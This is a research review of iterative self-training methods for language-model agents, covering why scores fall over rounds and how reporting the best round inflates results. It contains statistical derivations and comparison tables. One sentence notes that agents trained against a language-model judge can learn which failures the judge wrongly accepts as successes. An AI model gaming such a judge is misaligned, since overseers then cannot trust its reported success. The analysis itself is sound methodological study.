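Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced OEL in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* and reported steady gains over successive rounds. They used two small puzzle games, Frozen Lake on a three-by-three grid and Sokoban with a single box, and didn't tell the model the rules. Qwen3-1.7B started with a pass rate of 7.3% in Frozen Lake, so it had far more left to learn than an agent that already solves half of its tasks.

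The teachers' prompts also differed. Dong and colleagues combined lessons from 15 to 50 games into general notes on rules and strategy, then applied the notes to other games. Jin and colleagues paired each attempt with a summary of that attempt, which is closer to a simpler variant that Dong and colleagues describe but didn't test. The version of OEL that collapsed was therefore slightly different from the one its developers tested.

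Whether an agent learns from notes about particular attempts or from general principles may be important. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, compared the two by training web-research agents through repeated self-distillation. Notes about particular attempts raised the agent's score in the first round, but it later fell below its starting point. In a sample of these notes, 94% contained text specific to one question. The benefit of general principles lasted longer, but performance could still decline.

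The more stable approach was to have the teacher carry out whole tasks, with notes in its prompt, and train the student only on the teacher's successful trajectories. This avoids a weakness of correcting the student's own attempts, where the teacher may have to advise on a search that has already gone wrong. After one update of the usual method, the student's trajectories had grown from an average of 2.5 turns to 21.9. But this approach requires running the teacher in the environment, whereas ReSAIL uses attempts the agent has already made.

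The filter for success may matter as much as the teacher. Jin and colleagues also tested EPD, which trains the student to copy the teacher's responses to recorded situations without checking whether they lead to success. With Qwen3-8B on unseen ALFWorld tasks, EPD's score fell from 62.0% to 46.6% over three rounds, while the score for RFT, which has the filter but no teacher, rose from 60.4% to 63.8%. The filter doesn't always prevent decline, since RFT's score fell from 66.0% to 58.7% in TextCraft.

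### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes older data into each round so that the model doesn't learn only from its newest attempts. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests replay on chat models with a method called DICE, which starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. By the DPO derivation, the log ratio of the probabilities that this model and its reference model assign to an answer serves as an implicit reward, so the model can rank its own answers without an outside judge. In each round, the model writes 16 answers per prompt, and DICE pairs the best with the worst after applying a length penalty. Half of the training data comes from these pairs and half from the original preference data.

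The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the first row, the reference model was reset between rounds, as in ETO.

| Training data | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Zephyr-7B, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| Half original, half new | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Training on old data alone ruined one model in the second round and left the other roughly where it was. This is good evidence for collecting new data but weaker evidence for replaying old data alongside it. With new pairs only, Zephyr scored 18.9 after the first round with the length correction, 0.1 points below the equal mixture. Before that correction, its win rate was higher without replay, at 19.3% compared with 17.7%. An equal mixture did best of the five proportions that Chen and colleagues tried over two rounds, but they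 saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

For agents, the kind of old data added to each round seems to matter. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in 11 environments with AgentEvol, which fine-tunes the agent on its own successful attempts. Scores improved more steadily when every round included the original demonstrations than when it included the previous round's attempts, which made scores fluctuate. That makes sense if the problem is drift, because the demonstrations stay the same, while the agent's recent attempts already contain whatever habits it has picked up.

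ETO also reuses demonstrations, but unlike IPR, it has no supervised loss to keep the agent likely to reproduce them. Replay also takes up training time that could go to new attempts, and it doesn't always prevent a decline. Ahuja and colleagues used a replay buffer, and their scores still fell.

### Restarting from the initial model

Another option is to keep the new data but discard the new weights. Like STaR, AgentEvol restarts training from the initial agent in each round, which Xi and colleagues say is meant to reduce overfitting and drift. An unwanted change can then reach the next round only through the attempts the agent collects.

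The best evidence that restarting helps comes from the trait experiments, where it stopped most of the growth under DPO. Xi and colleagues' test of data mixtures varied the training data but not the starting weights, so it doesn't show how much restarting contributed.

The drawback of restarting is that the agent has to relearn everything from the current round's data. AgentEvol doesn't keep attempts from earlier rounds, so round 4 uses only the demonstrations and the successes from round 4. The agent attempts each task once per round. If it solves a task in round 2 and fails it in round 3, the solution drops out of the data unless a demonstration covers it. Keeping the attempts from every round, as DAgger does, would avoid this loss, but the training set would grow each round and contain more outdated behaviour.

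Restarting also doesn't help if the initial model is too weak. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 couldn't start the STaR loop even on arithmetic, because the model must do better than chance in the first round.

### Giving the agent new tasks

If agents decline because they train repeatedly on the same tasks, new tasks should help. Xi and colleagues compared AgentEvol on the tasks its demonstrations covered with AgentEvol on a wider set of tasks.

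| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 66.5 | 77.5 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| AgentEvol, same tasks as the demonstrations | 70.0 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 49.0 |
| AgentEvol, wider set of tasks | 77.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| DPO on successes and failures | 75.0 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 58.0 |

The gains were between 1.4 and 5.0 points with only the tasks covered by the demonstrations, and between 10.5 and 21.0 points with the wider set. ETO explores only the tasks its demonstrations cover, which suggests that it missed much of the possible improvement. But more tasks also mean more attempts and more training data. In WebShop, up to 6,710 tasks were available, compared with about 1,000 demonstrations. Attempting the original tasks more often might have closed part of the gap, but probably not much of it, since making three attempts per task instead of one added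 only 0.7 to 3.0 points on the wider set.

AgentEvol takes its tasks from a fixed pool, while *WebRL*, an online method for web agents, generates new ones during training. As *AutoGLM* (2024) describes it, when the agent fails an instruction, the system rewrites it into harder and easier versions. If the agent can't find a product by colour, size and price, for example, an easier version might ask for the colour alone. A critic filters these versions, and the agent attempts those that pass in the next phase. The new tasks should keep informative failures from running out as the agent improves.

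*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) also builds new tasks from the agent's failures. Its method, MiRA, adds rewards for reaching subgoals and filters the old attempts it replays. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, MiRA raised Gemma3-12B's score from 6.4% to 43.0%, compared with 38.8% for WebRL. Since MiRA changes several things at once, it's unclear from these scores how much the new tasks contributed.

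Newly invented tasks lack the stored product data that WebShop uses to compute its reward, so WebRL and MiRA use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Each round of training gives the agent another chance to learn which failures the judge accepts as successes.

A simulated environment is another source of new experience. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improving web agents often stagnate because their exploration is limited. They train a second model to predict the next web page, then use it in place of the web to generate more training data.

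### Updating the reward model

A learned judge can become outdated because it was trained on the agent's earlier attempts, and the improved agent makes different mistakes. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the judge together with the model it scores. Their generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answers mathematics problems, and their judge is a reward model that scores each step of an answer. In each of three rounds, the larger model DeepSeek-V3 labelled the generator's latest answers, and the reward model was trained on those labels. The generator was then trained with DPO on pairs of answers that the reward model selected.

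The generator's average accuracy rose from 56.7% before training to 62.7% after the first round and 65.8% after the third. The reward model also became better at spotting wrong steps. But the gain from the first round to the third reflects both a better reward model and two more rounds of DPO. The labels also add knowledge from a stronger model, which requires about 7,500 queries per round.

This remedy does little for ETO in its original environments, where a program computes the reward and can't become outdated in the same way. It applies more directly to methods that learn part of their feedback, such as IPR with its fixed scorer or Gao and colleagues' method with its world model. Tu and colleagues also trained a mathematics model with repeated DPO, using a right-or-wrong check instead of a reward model. Their model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks, close to the 48.8% that an online reinforcement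 learning method reached with the same base model. So a fixed check may be enough where answers are easy to check.

### Exploring first and imitating later

An agent may settle on the first method that works if it imitates its past successes too early, but it may never become reliable if it explores too much. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to balance imitation and exploration with a method called SPEAR, which stores good attempts in a buffer and trains the agent on them again later. Early in training, an extra reward encourages the agent to use its tools often. Imitation of the stored successes gets more weight as training continues. SPEAR also steers the entropy of the agent's actions to keep it from collapsing or growing out of control.

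SPEAR raised success rates by up to 16.1 percentage points in ALFWorld and 20.7 in WebShop when added to GRPO. When added to GiGPO, a stronger method, it raised them by up to 5.1 and 11.8 points. Qin and colleagues estimate that SPEAR requires 10% to 25% more computation in theory, and they describe its effect on running time as negligible.

These gains in success rate come from online training without separate rounds, so they don't show whether SPEAR would prevent a drop in round 3 or 4. The idea could still apply to repeated rounds if the agent made several varied attempts at each task in the first rounds, and later rounds gave more weight to a supervised loss on the best attempts. That would address the loss of variety that Wu and colleagues measured over repeated rounds. An ordinary replay buffer might make that loss worse by repeating the same few solutions.

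### Which remedies have lasted more than three rounds?

ReSAIL and the updated reward model each ran for three rounds, and DICE's published scores cover two. By the third round, ReSAIL's scores had not fallen and the reward-model run was still improving, so scores could still peak in a later round.

AgentEvol ran for four rounds, and its gains shrank towards the end. IPR ran for five with its supervised loss, and its scores fell in the fifth. The longest runs used newly generated tasks. MiRA trained for six phases and WebRL for at least eight (a phase is roughly a round). Both also penalize the agent for moving away from a reference model, and MiRA filters its old data, so new tasks may not be the only reason they could continue for so long.

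The simplest protection for ETO is to stop at the round with the best validation score. This avoids keeping a damaged agent but doesn't make later rounds useful. For that, the evidence on agents best supports using a wider set of tasks, which gave the largest gains in a direct comparison, followed by setting a firmer limit on how much the model changes in each round, which was the deciding factor in ReSAIL. No published work has tested either change with ETO's preference loss for more than three rounds.

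## How much does reporting the best round inflate a score?

Best-round reporting means giving the highest score that any round reached as the method's result. If a developer chooses the best round using the same test tasks as the published result, that result will tend to be too high. IPR's published scores are best-round scores, and ETO's appear to be too.

### How ETO and IPR chose their rounds

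*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* discloses in the caption of its main results table that the ETO and IPR rows show the best performance across all iterations. IPR's best round was the fourth on WebShop and InterCodeSQL and the third on unseen ALFWorld tasks. The paper gives four as its limit on rounds but also includes scores for a fifth, so each IPR result is the highest of four or five scores.

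The ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld in that table match those of Song and colleagues to the decimal, even though IPR's training sets were smaller (for example, 1,624 WebShop tasks instead of 1,938). The IPR researchers probably copied the published scores instead of rerunning ETO.

Those scores were already peaks. Song and colleagues ran two rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld but only one in ALFWorld, and their own plots peak at exactly those rounds. They don't explain the choice, but they probably made it after seeing such plots, since it is hard to see why else they would use a single round for ALFWorld alone.

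This would be fine if the plots came from a validation set, a set of tasks kept apart for such decisions. Neither paper describes one, and both list only training and test tasks. Song and colleagues could have used ScienceWorld's development set, which they instead used as their seen test set, or some of the unused WebShop requests.

The code supports the same conclusion. In the instructions Song and colleagues published with their code, the pipeline evaluates the agent after cloning and again after every round, and the sample evaluation command selects the test split. The instructions for *Watch Every Step!* have the same loop and command, and neither set mentions a validation step. None of this proves that the researchers picked rounds by test score, but it is the most likely explanation.

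The IPR researchers may have chosen other settings in the same way. They searched over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, but didn't state which tasks they used to compare the settings.

ETO's scores have one protection against inflation that IPR's may lack. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld each have two test sets, one of seen tasks and one of unseen tasks, and Song and colleagues used the same number of rounds for both sets. If they chose that number using only one set, the scores on the other are close to a fair test. Both scores would be inflated only if they used both sets to choose it.

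### Why the highest of several scores is too high

An agent's test score is its true ability plus an error that depends on which tasks are in the test. True ability here means the average score the agent would get over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The errors average zero over many tests, but the round with the highest score probably had a positive error, because a positive error makes a round more likely to score highest.

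Suppose five rounds produce five agents that would each solve 72% of tasks in the long run. On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, they might solve 93, 102, 97, 91 and 101. Reporting the best round would give a success rate of 76.1%, about 4 points too high.

We can work out the average size of this effect. Take two equally good agents whose errors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of a single score. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

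$$\max(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}.$$

The midpoint averages zero. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(e_1, e_2)] = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

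With three, four and five rounds, the average rises to 0.85, 1.03 and 1.16 standard errors.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because every round faces the same test tasks. If the test happens to contain many easy tasks, all the scores go up together, and this shared luck can't help one round beat another. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two rounds. Each error then splits into a part that all rounds share and a separate part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Only the separate part affects which round comes out on top, so

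$$\text{expected inflation} = c_n\, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_n$ is the constant for $n$ rounds. At a success rate of 72% on 134 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 134}$, or 3.9 percentage points.

| Rounds to choose from | $c_n$ | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
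| 4 | 1.03 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |

The true correlation for ETO and IPR is unknown, because neither paper gives per-task results for each round. If two agents each solve 72% of the 134 tasks, a correlation of 0.7 means they get different results on about 16 of them. That seems plausible for successive versions of the same agent. If they differed on more tasks, the inflation would be larger.

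WebShop has more test tasks than ALFWorld, and its rewards should vary less from task to task. If those rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of five rounds is too high by 2.5 points when the rounds' errors are independent, and by 1.4 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

All these figures are for rounds that produce equally good agents. If one agent is clearly better, it will usually score highest, and luck will inflate the best score less. With two rounds in ALFWorld and a correlation of 0.7, the inflation falls from 1.2 points to 0.3 if one agent is truly 5 points better than the other.

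Choosing other settings by test score would add to the inflation, which grows slowly with the number of scores. Four combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, each run for five rounds, would give 20 scores to choose from and raise the constant from 1.16 to 1.87.

This inflation matters most in comparisons with methods that have only one score to report, such as cloning. ETO's gain over cloning in WebShop was 4.3 points. If Song and colleagues chose the best of three equally good rounds, inflation would account for about 1.0 point of that gain if the rounds' errors had a correlation of 0.7, or 1.8 points if the errors were independent. Most of the gain would remain in either case. The 12-point gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is far too large to be explained by choosing among a few rounds.

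### Does IPR still beat ETO?

IPR's reported lead over ETO on unseen ALFWorld tasks is 2.3 points, or about three tasks. Picking the best of five equally good rounds could produce a lead of that size by itself, even with a correlation of 0.7 between rounds.

But ETO's score is also from its best round, so some of the inflation cancels. With the same correlation, IPR's best of five rounds would be too high by 2.5 points and ETO's best of three by 1.8, a difference of only 0.7 points in IPR's favour. Less of the inflation probably cancels in ALFWorld. ETO's later rounds there fell below the cloned agent, so its first round could be the best without much luck. IPR's last three rounds were within 3.3 points of one another, so luck could more easily have decided which was best.

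Using the same IPR round in every environment also shows how much the choice of round matters. The table shows IPR's score minus ETO's best score, using the scores by round in *Watch Every Step!*. A negative number means ETO scored higher.

| IPR's round | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each environment, as reported | +3.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |
| Round 1 | −3.8 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
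| Round 2 | −3.7 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| Round 3 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Round 4 | +3.9 | +4.1 | +1.1 |
| Round 5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 |

If we score IPR at round 3 instead of at its best round, its lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.8 in WebShop and from 4.1 to 2.0 in InterCodeSQL. The lead in ALFWorld stays at 2.3 because round 3 was the best round there. IPR is ahead in all three environments after rounds 3 and 4. After round 5 it leads only in WebShop and InterCodeSQL, and its average lead across the three environments is only 0.1 points.

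One reason to use round 3 is that the IPR paper uses three rounds to compare training times. On WebShop, it reports 2.5 hours for ETO and 5.3 hours for three rounds of IPR, and weighs the extra time against an improvement of nearly 6%. But that improvement comes from round 4. After three rounds, IPR's score was only 1.2% higher than ETO's. A fourth round would bring IPR's training time to about 7 hours, which is still less than three times ETO's, so the paper's conclusion about training time roughly holds, but the comparison should have used the same number of rounds for the time and the score.

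Using round 4, the paper's stated limit, could also be justified. IPR's leads would then be 3.9, 4.1 and 1.1 points, close to the reported ones. Picking round 3 after seeing the table would also be selecting by result, this time against IPR.

The table also puts IPR at a disadvantage, because it reports IPR at a fixed round but ETO at its best round. If both methods had to stop after round 3, IPR would lead by at least 0.8 points on WebShop, since ETO scored no higher there after round 3 than after round 2. In ALFWorld, Song and colleagues found that ETO had fallen below the cloned agent by round 3. If their plot shows unseen tasks, on which the cloned agent scored 67.2, IPR would lead by more than 7.5 points. Fixing a later round would therefore lower ETO's ALFWorld score much more than IPR's.

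Stopping both methods early would favour ETO. It led IPR by 3.7 points in WebShop after round 2 and by the same margin on unseen ALFWorld tasks after round 1. IPR seems to need more rounds to overtake ETO, and each of its rounds also takes more computation. This can't be checked on InterCodeSQL, because the IPR researchers report only one score for ETO there.

IPR is probably better than ETO when both can run for three or four rounds, but the evidence that it leads by about 4 points is weaker than it looks. IPR also leads with three other base models, which supports the direction of the result. Those scores are weaker evidence for the size of the lead, since the paper doesn't report which rounds they came from.

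### Measuring the inflation directly

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures how much of a gain disappears on fresh test items. The study uses 75 completed supervised fine-tuning runs on mathematics or common-sense questions, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

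For each run, Chang and colleagues randomly split the test questions in half. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, then compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They did this for 200 random splits, using each half in turn to pick the checkpoint. The table shows the average gain over the last checkpoint, in percentage points.

| How they chose the checkpoint | Gain on the questions used to choose | Gain on the other questions | Difference |
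|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1.33 | 0.05 | 1.29 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.31 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. Almost all of the 1.33-point gain disappeared on the other questions, and the remaining 0.05 points could easily be zero. Chang and colleagues call the part that disappeared same-item optimism, and their 95% confidence interval for it is 1.01 to 1.59 points.

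The method in the second row finds the most common answer to each question among all the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It never uses the correct answers, but the checkpoint it picked still looked 0.31 points better on the questions used to pick it. Selecting without the correct answers therefore reduces same-item optimism but doesn't remove it.

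When Chang and colleagues used all the test questions both to choose the best checkpoint and to score it, that checkpoint beat the last one by 0.97 points. If the gain is mostly noise, we would expect it to drop from 1.33 to about this size, because doubling the number of questions divides the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$, and 1.33 divided by $\sqrt{2}$ is 0.94.

In the median run, the most accurate checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the least accurate one. But when Chang and colleagues chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation questions, it did no better on average than the last checkpoint. Over 81 runs, the difference was −0.01 points, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.24.

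In 60 mathematics runs, using about 310 validation questions instead of 32 to choose a checkpoint raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. That only made the chosen checkpoint as accurate as the last one. With 32 questions, it had been slightly less accurate, although that difference could be chance.

These results come from supervised training, and the lack of gain on new questions may not carry over to agents trained in rounds. The checkpoints were mostly 25 updates apart in a single run, and the learning rate declined towards the end, so the late checkpoints were probably very similar. An ETO round in WebShop is several times as long as that interval and uses newly collected data. The last checkpoint was a good choice in these runs, whereas ETO's last round in ALFWorld was worse than no preference training. Choosing an earlier round there has a real benefit, even if the reported score exaggerates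 it.

Same-item optimism should carry over to agents, because it requires only noisy scores and a choice based on them, but it could be smaller or larger. Having only three to five rounds to choose from reduces it. Smaller tests increase it because their scores have larger errors, and ETO's test sets have 134 to 241 tasks, while even the smallest halves in these experiments had 250 questions.

If researchers kept each round's results for individual tasks, they could run the same experiment on agents without training them again. They would choose ETO's and IPR's best rounds on half of the WebShop test tasks and score those rounds on the other half. Each half would have only 100 tasks, so the errors would be larger than in the published scores, and researchers would again need to average the result over many random splits.

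### A separate checkpoint for each metric

For ImProver 2, which rewrites Lean proofs, Ahuja and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three metrics. They reported round 3 for length and modularity but round 2 for dependencies. Stopping separate models at different rounds is fine, as long as the choice of round doesn't depend on the test theorems.

Ahuja and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how they chose which checkpoint to report. They removed the test theorems and the files containing them, then set aside 20% of the remaining files for validation. They write that they trained each model until its validation score got worse, then reported the best checkpoint. But in their outline of the training loop, they score each new model on the test set and repeat until the average improvement settles. They also refer to the peaks in their table of test scores when they explain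 why they chose a different checkpoint for each metric.

The paper doesn't give validation scores for each round, so we can't tell whether the reported rounds were chosen using the validation theorems or the test theorems. If the validation theorems were used, the reported scores are fair, and the test scores happened to peak in the same rounds. If the test theorems were used, the reported scores are somewhat inflated, because the same theorems were used both to choose the rounds and to score them.

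The next table shows how the results would change with a different choice. Scores are average improvements over the original proofs. The two OpenAI GPT models did not get the extra information about each proof that ImProver 2 receives.

| | Length | Modularity | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImProver 2, as reported | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| ImProver 2, round 2 | 0.318 | 0.134 | 0.206 |
| ImProver 2, round 3 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
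| ImProver 2, last round | 0.299 | 0.096 | 0.165 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.321 | 0.075 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5-high | 0.660 | 0.120 | 0.208 |

Stopping all three models after round 2 would hardly change the results. If they stopped after round 3, ImProver 2 would no longer nearly tie GPT-5-high on dependencies and would fall behind GPT-oss-120B. ImProver 2 leads on modularity at rounds 2 and 3 but not at the last round. That lead also depends on the GPT models working without the extra information ImProver 2 had, since GPT-5-high scored 0.183 when given it. The information available to the models therefore matters more for this comparison than which round Ahuja and colleagues chose.

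All these scores also use the best of 16 attempts at each theorem. This doesn't inflate the score the way reporting the best round does. Someone using the model could generate 16 rewrites of any new proof, let Lean check them and keep the best valid one, because the metric is easy to compute. But a developer can't choose a training round by its scores on tasks that users haven't brought yet.

In another of the paper's tables, which compares models by the share of theorems for which they found a valid and better proof, ImProver 2's figures match the last round for each metric, not the best one. On modularity, the last round's 6.5% puts ImProver 2 behind GPT-5-high, at 9.2%. The round behind its headline modularity score reached 11.8%, which would have put it ahead. On dependencies, the table gives 6.9%, while the round behind the headline score reached 10.6%. The two tables therefore describe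 different models under the same name, and the inconsistency makes ImProver 2 look worse in this comparison.

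## How should agents trained in rounds be compared?

Five rounds of training produce five agents, but a results table usually lists one score per method. Researchers can choose that score in several ways, and each suits a different question.

| Rule | Question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | How good is the agent if training runs as planned and nobody intervenes? | One bad final round decides the result |
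| Round fixed in advance | Which method gives the better agent for a set amount of training? | Favours methods that peak near that round |
| Best round on validation tasks | How good an agent would a developer get by checking every round and keeping the best? | Needs tasks kept apart from the test |
| Best round on the test | How high did the test score ever get? | The score is partly luck |
| Whole curve | How does the agent change as training continues? | Gives no single number for ranking methods |

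The validation rule comes closest to what someone would do if they wanted to train an agent and then use it. The last-round score matters more if the agent will keep training on its own attempts with nobody checking it.

### The same scores under different rules

Jin and colleagues compare methods mainly by their success rates in the last of three rounds. On unseen ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B, adding ReSAIL to the self-distillation method OEL raised the third-round success rate by 37.0 points. The table applies other comparison rules to the same success rates. The version of GRPO used here trains on recorded attempts.

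| Method | Round 1 | Best round | Last round | Average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 60.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| GRPO | 62.8 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| EPD | 62.0 | 62.0 | 46.6 | 54.9 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 59.8 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 66.7 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 74.2 |

ReSAIL leads plain OEL by 4.1 points after one round, by 11.7 when each is scored at its best round, and by 37.0 at the final round. Among the five methods without ReSAIL, OEL narrowly ranks first by best round but ranks last by final round.

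Jin and colleagues tested ReSAIL with two base methods, two model sizes and three test sets. It leads in all 12 comparisons, whether they use each agent's last round or its best round, but its average lead is 22.5 points with last rounds and 10.9 with best rounds. On TextCraft with Qwen3-4B, its lead over OEL shrinks from 20.3 points with last rounds to 2.0 with best rounds, which is less than the spread Jin and colleagues found when they tested the same agent several times.

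ReSAIL's lead over OEL depends on whether a developer keeps OEL's best agent or its last one. OEL scored 66.7% after its first round and then lost 25 points, a drop that even a small validation set would reveal. A developer who checked would keep the first-round agent, and ReSAIL's lead would be roughly 11.7 points. The lead is 37 points for a developer who trains for three rounds regardless of validation scores.

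Reporting best rounds enlarged IPR's lead over ETO, but it shrinks the newer method's lead in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which checked this effect on its own results. The paper used online reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without agents. Its training method goes back to a point partway through a written solution, has the model continue from there twice, and uses the outcomes to judge the step. The paper compared four ways to choose that point. One baseline used the midpoint, and the other used the place where the model's wording was least certain. The two new methods looked for the step that most changed the model's prediction of its final answer.

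Three models and two subjects brought the total to 24 training runs. The researchers scored each run every 20 steps on the benchmarks they reported and used the checkpoint with the best average. They then recalculated the results using the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, and again using the same number of steps for every run in a group.

Picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than using a fixed number of steps, raised the baselines by 1.98 points on average and the new methods by 1.71, so it doesn't explain the new methods' lead. These best-checkpoint scores were 0.52 points above the ones the paper reports, so the reported scores must be about 1.3 points above the fixed-step ones, which is more than some of the leads in the paper. In mathematics, a new method stays ahead with all three models under every rule for choosing checkpoints. On code with Qwen3-4B,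 the four methods are within 0.8 points of one another, and at a fixed number of steps a baseline takes the lead from one of the new methods.

The runs also differed in length. In mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, the midpoint baseline ran for 460 steps and one of the new methods ran for 340, so the baseline had 23 chances at a high score and the new method had 17. On code, that new method had the longest run. When the researchers cut every run to 440 steps, its lead over the next-best method fell from 3.4 points to 1.6.

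The choice of metric, like the choice of round, can change which method looks best. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a comparison of several ways to stabilise the training of one large model. One method had the best validation accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. The first method had no validation scores after step 40, so it won only because the comparison stopped there. Verma advises choosing the metric and the budget before the runs start, then reporting every metric for every method.

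### Choosing a round without using the test tasks

Validation takes extra attempts after every round, and some environments have few spare tasks. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use only rewards that the training run has already logged. For each checkpoint, their method takes the training questions from the previous 100 steps and ranks them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log probability per token of its answers. It keeps the most uncertain few percent, $W$, and averages their rewards:

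$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{s \in W} R_s.$$

The method then picks the checkpoint with the highest score. The idea is that easy questions can't distinguish between checkpoints, because the model answers them correctly at every checkpoint.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on grade-school mathematics, with three random seeds each, and chose among ten checkpoints per run. The checkpoints their method chose averaged 19.2% across the models and four harder benchmarks, compared with 18.5% for the last checkpoints and 18.4% for those with the best validation reward. This advantage is small, and two thirds of the gain over the last checkpoint comes from a benchmark with only 50 problems. Choosing by validation did no better than taking the last checkpoint, as in the supervised runs that Chang and colleagues studied. That may not hold for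 agents trained in rounds, because their last checkpoint can be far worse than an earlier one.

The method would need a change to work with ETO. Nguyen and colleagues' runs lasted 1,000 steps with 8 questions each, about one pass through the 7,500 training questions, so most of the logged rewards came from questions the model hadn't trained on yet. An ETO agent attempts the same tasks every round, so it may earn high rewards only because it has memorised them.

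Giving each round new tasks would solve this problem. The rewards an agent collects while exploring would then be a fair validation score for that agent. Only the final agent would need additional attempts, because no later round uses it to explore.

A model can also write its own validation tasks. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning without any human-labelled data. Qwen3-14B wrote the scenarios, questions and answers, then filtered out poor ones. Of the 2,816 examples accepted for supervised fine-tuning, they used 2,759 for training and 57 for validation.

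Such examples leave the benchmarks untouched, but a set of 57 can measure accuracy only to within about 13 percentage points. They also share the model's blind spots. When people reviewed 100 examples, they agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Invented tasks are unnecessary for WebShop because ETO left most of that benchmark's requests unused.

When there are no spare tasks, cross-validation can choose a checkpoint on some of the test tasks and score it on the others. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. They had eight checkpoints for each add-on and 100 test prompts. They randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. Their rule was to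 report the checkpoint that won most often.

In six of seven settings, they reported the checkpoint that the splits favoured. In the seventh, the splits favoured step 125, but they kept step 25 because its descriptions were more general. Step 125 scored within a point of step 25 on all 100 prompts, so the exception made little difference.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the average score on the held-out halves was within 0.3 percentage points of the reported score in every setting. Their description doesn't make clear whether they chose a new checkpoint for each split. If they did, the result is reassuring. If they scored only the reported checkpoint on every half, a close match was nearly guaranteed, because the average of one checkpoint's scores over many random halves is about the same as its score on the full set.

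A researcher who uses this approach for agents should choose a round separately for each split and report the average held-out score. Picking the round that wins most often still uses all the test tasks, so that round's score on the full set can be too high.

### How many test tasks and training runs are enough?

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some checkpoints with similar scores changed order in the ranking.

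The 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table gives this margin for a success rate of 50%, where it is largest.

| Number of test tasks | Margin for one agent's score |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 134 (ALFWorld, unseen) | ±8.5 points |
| 200 (WebShop) | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
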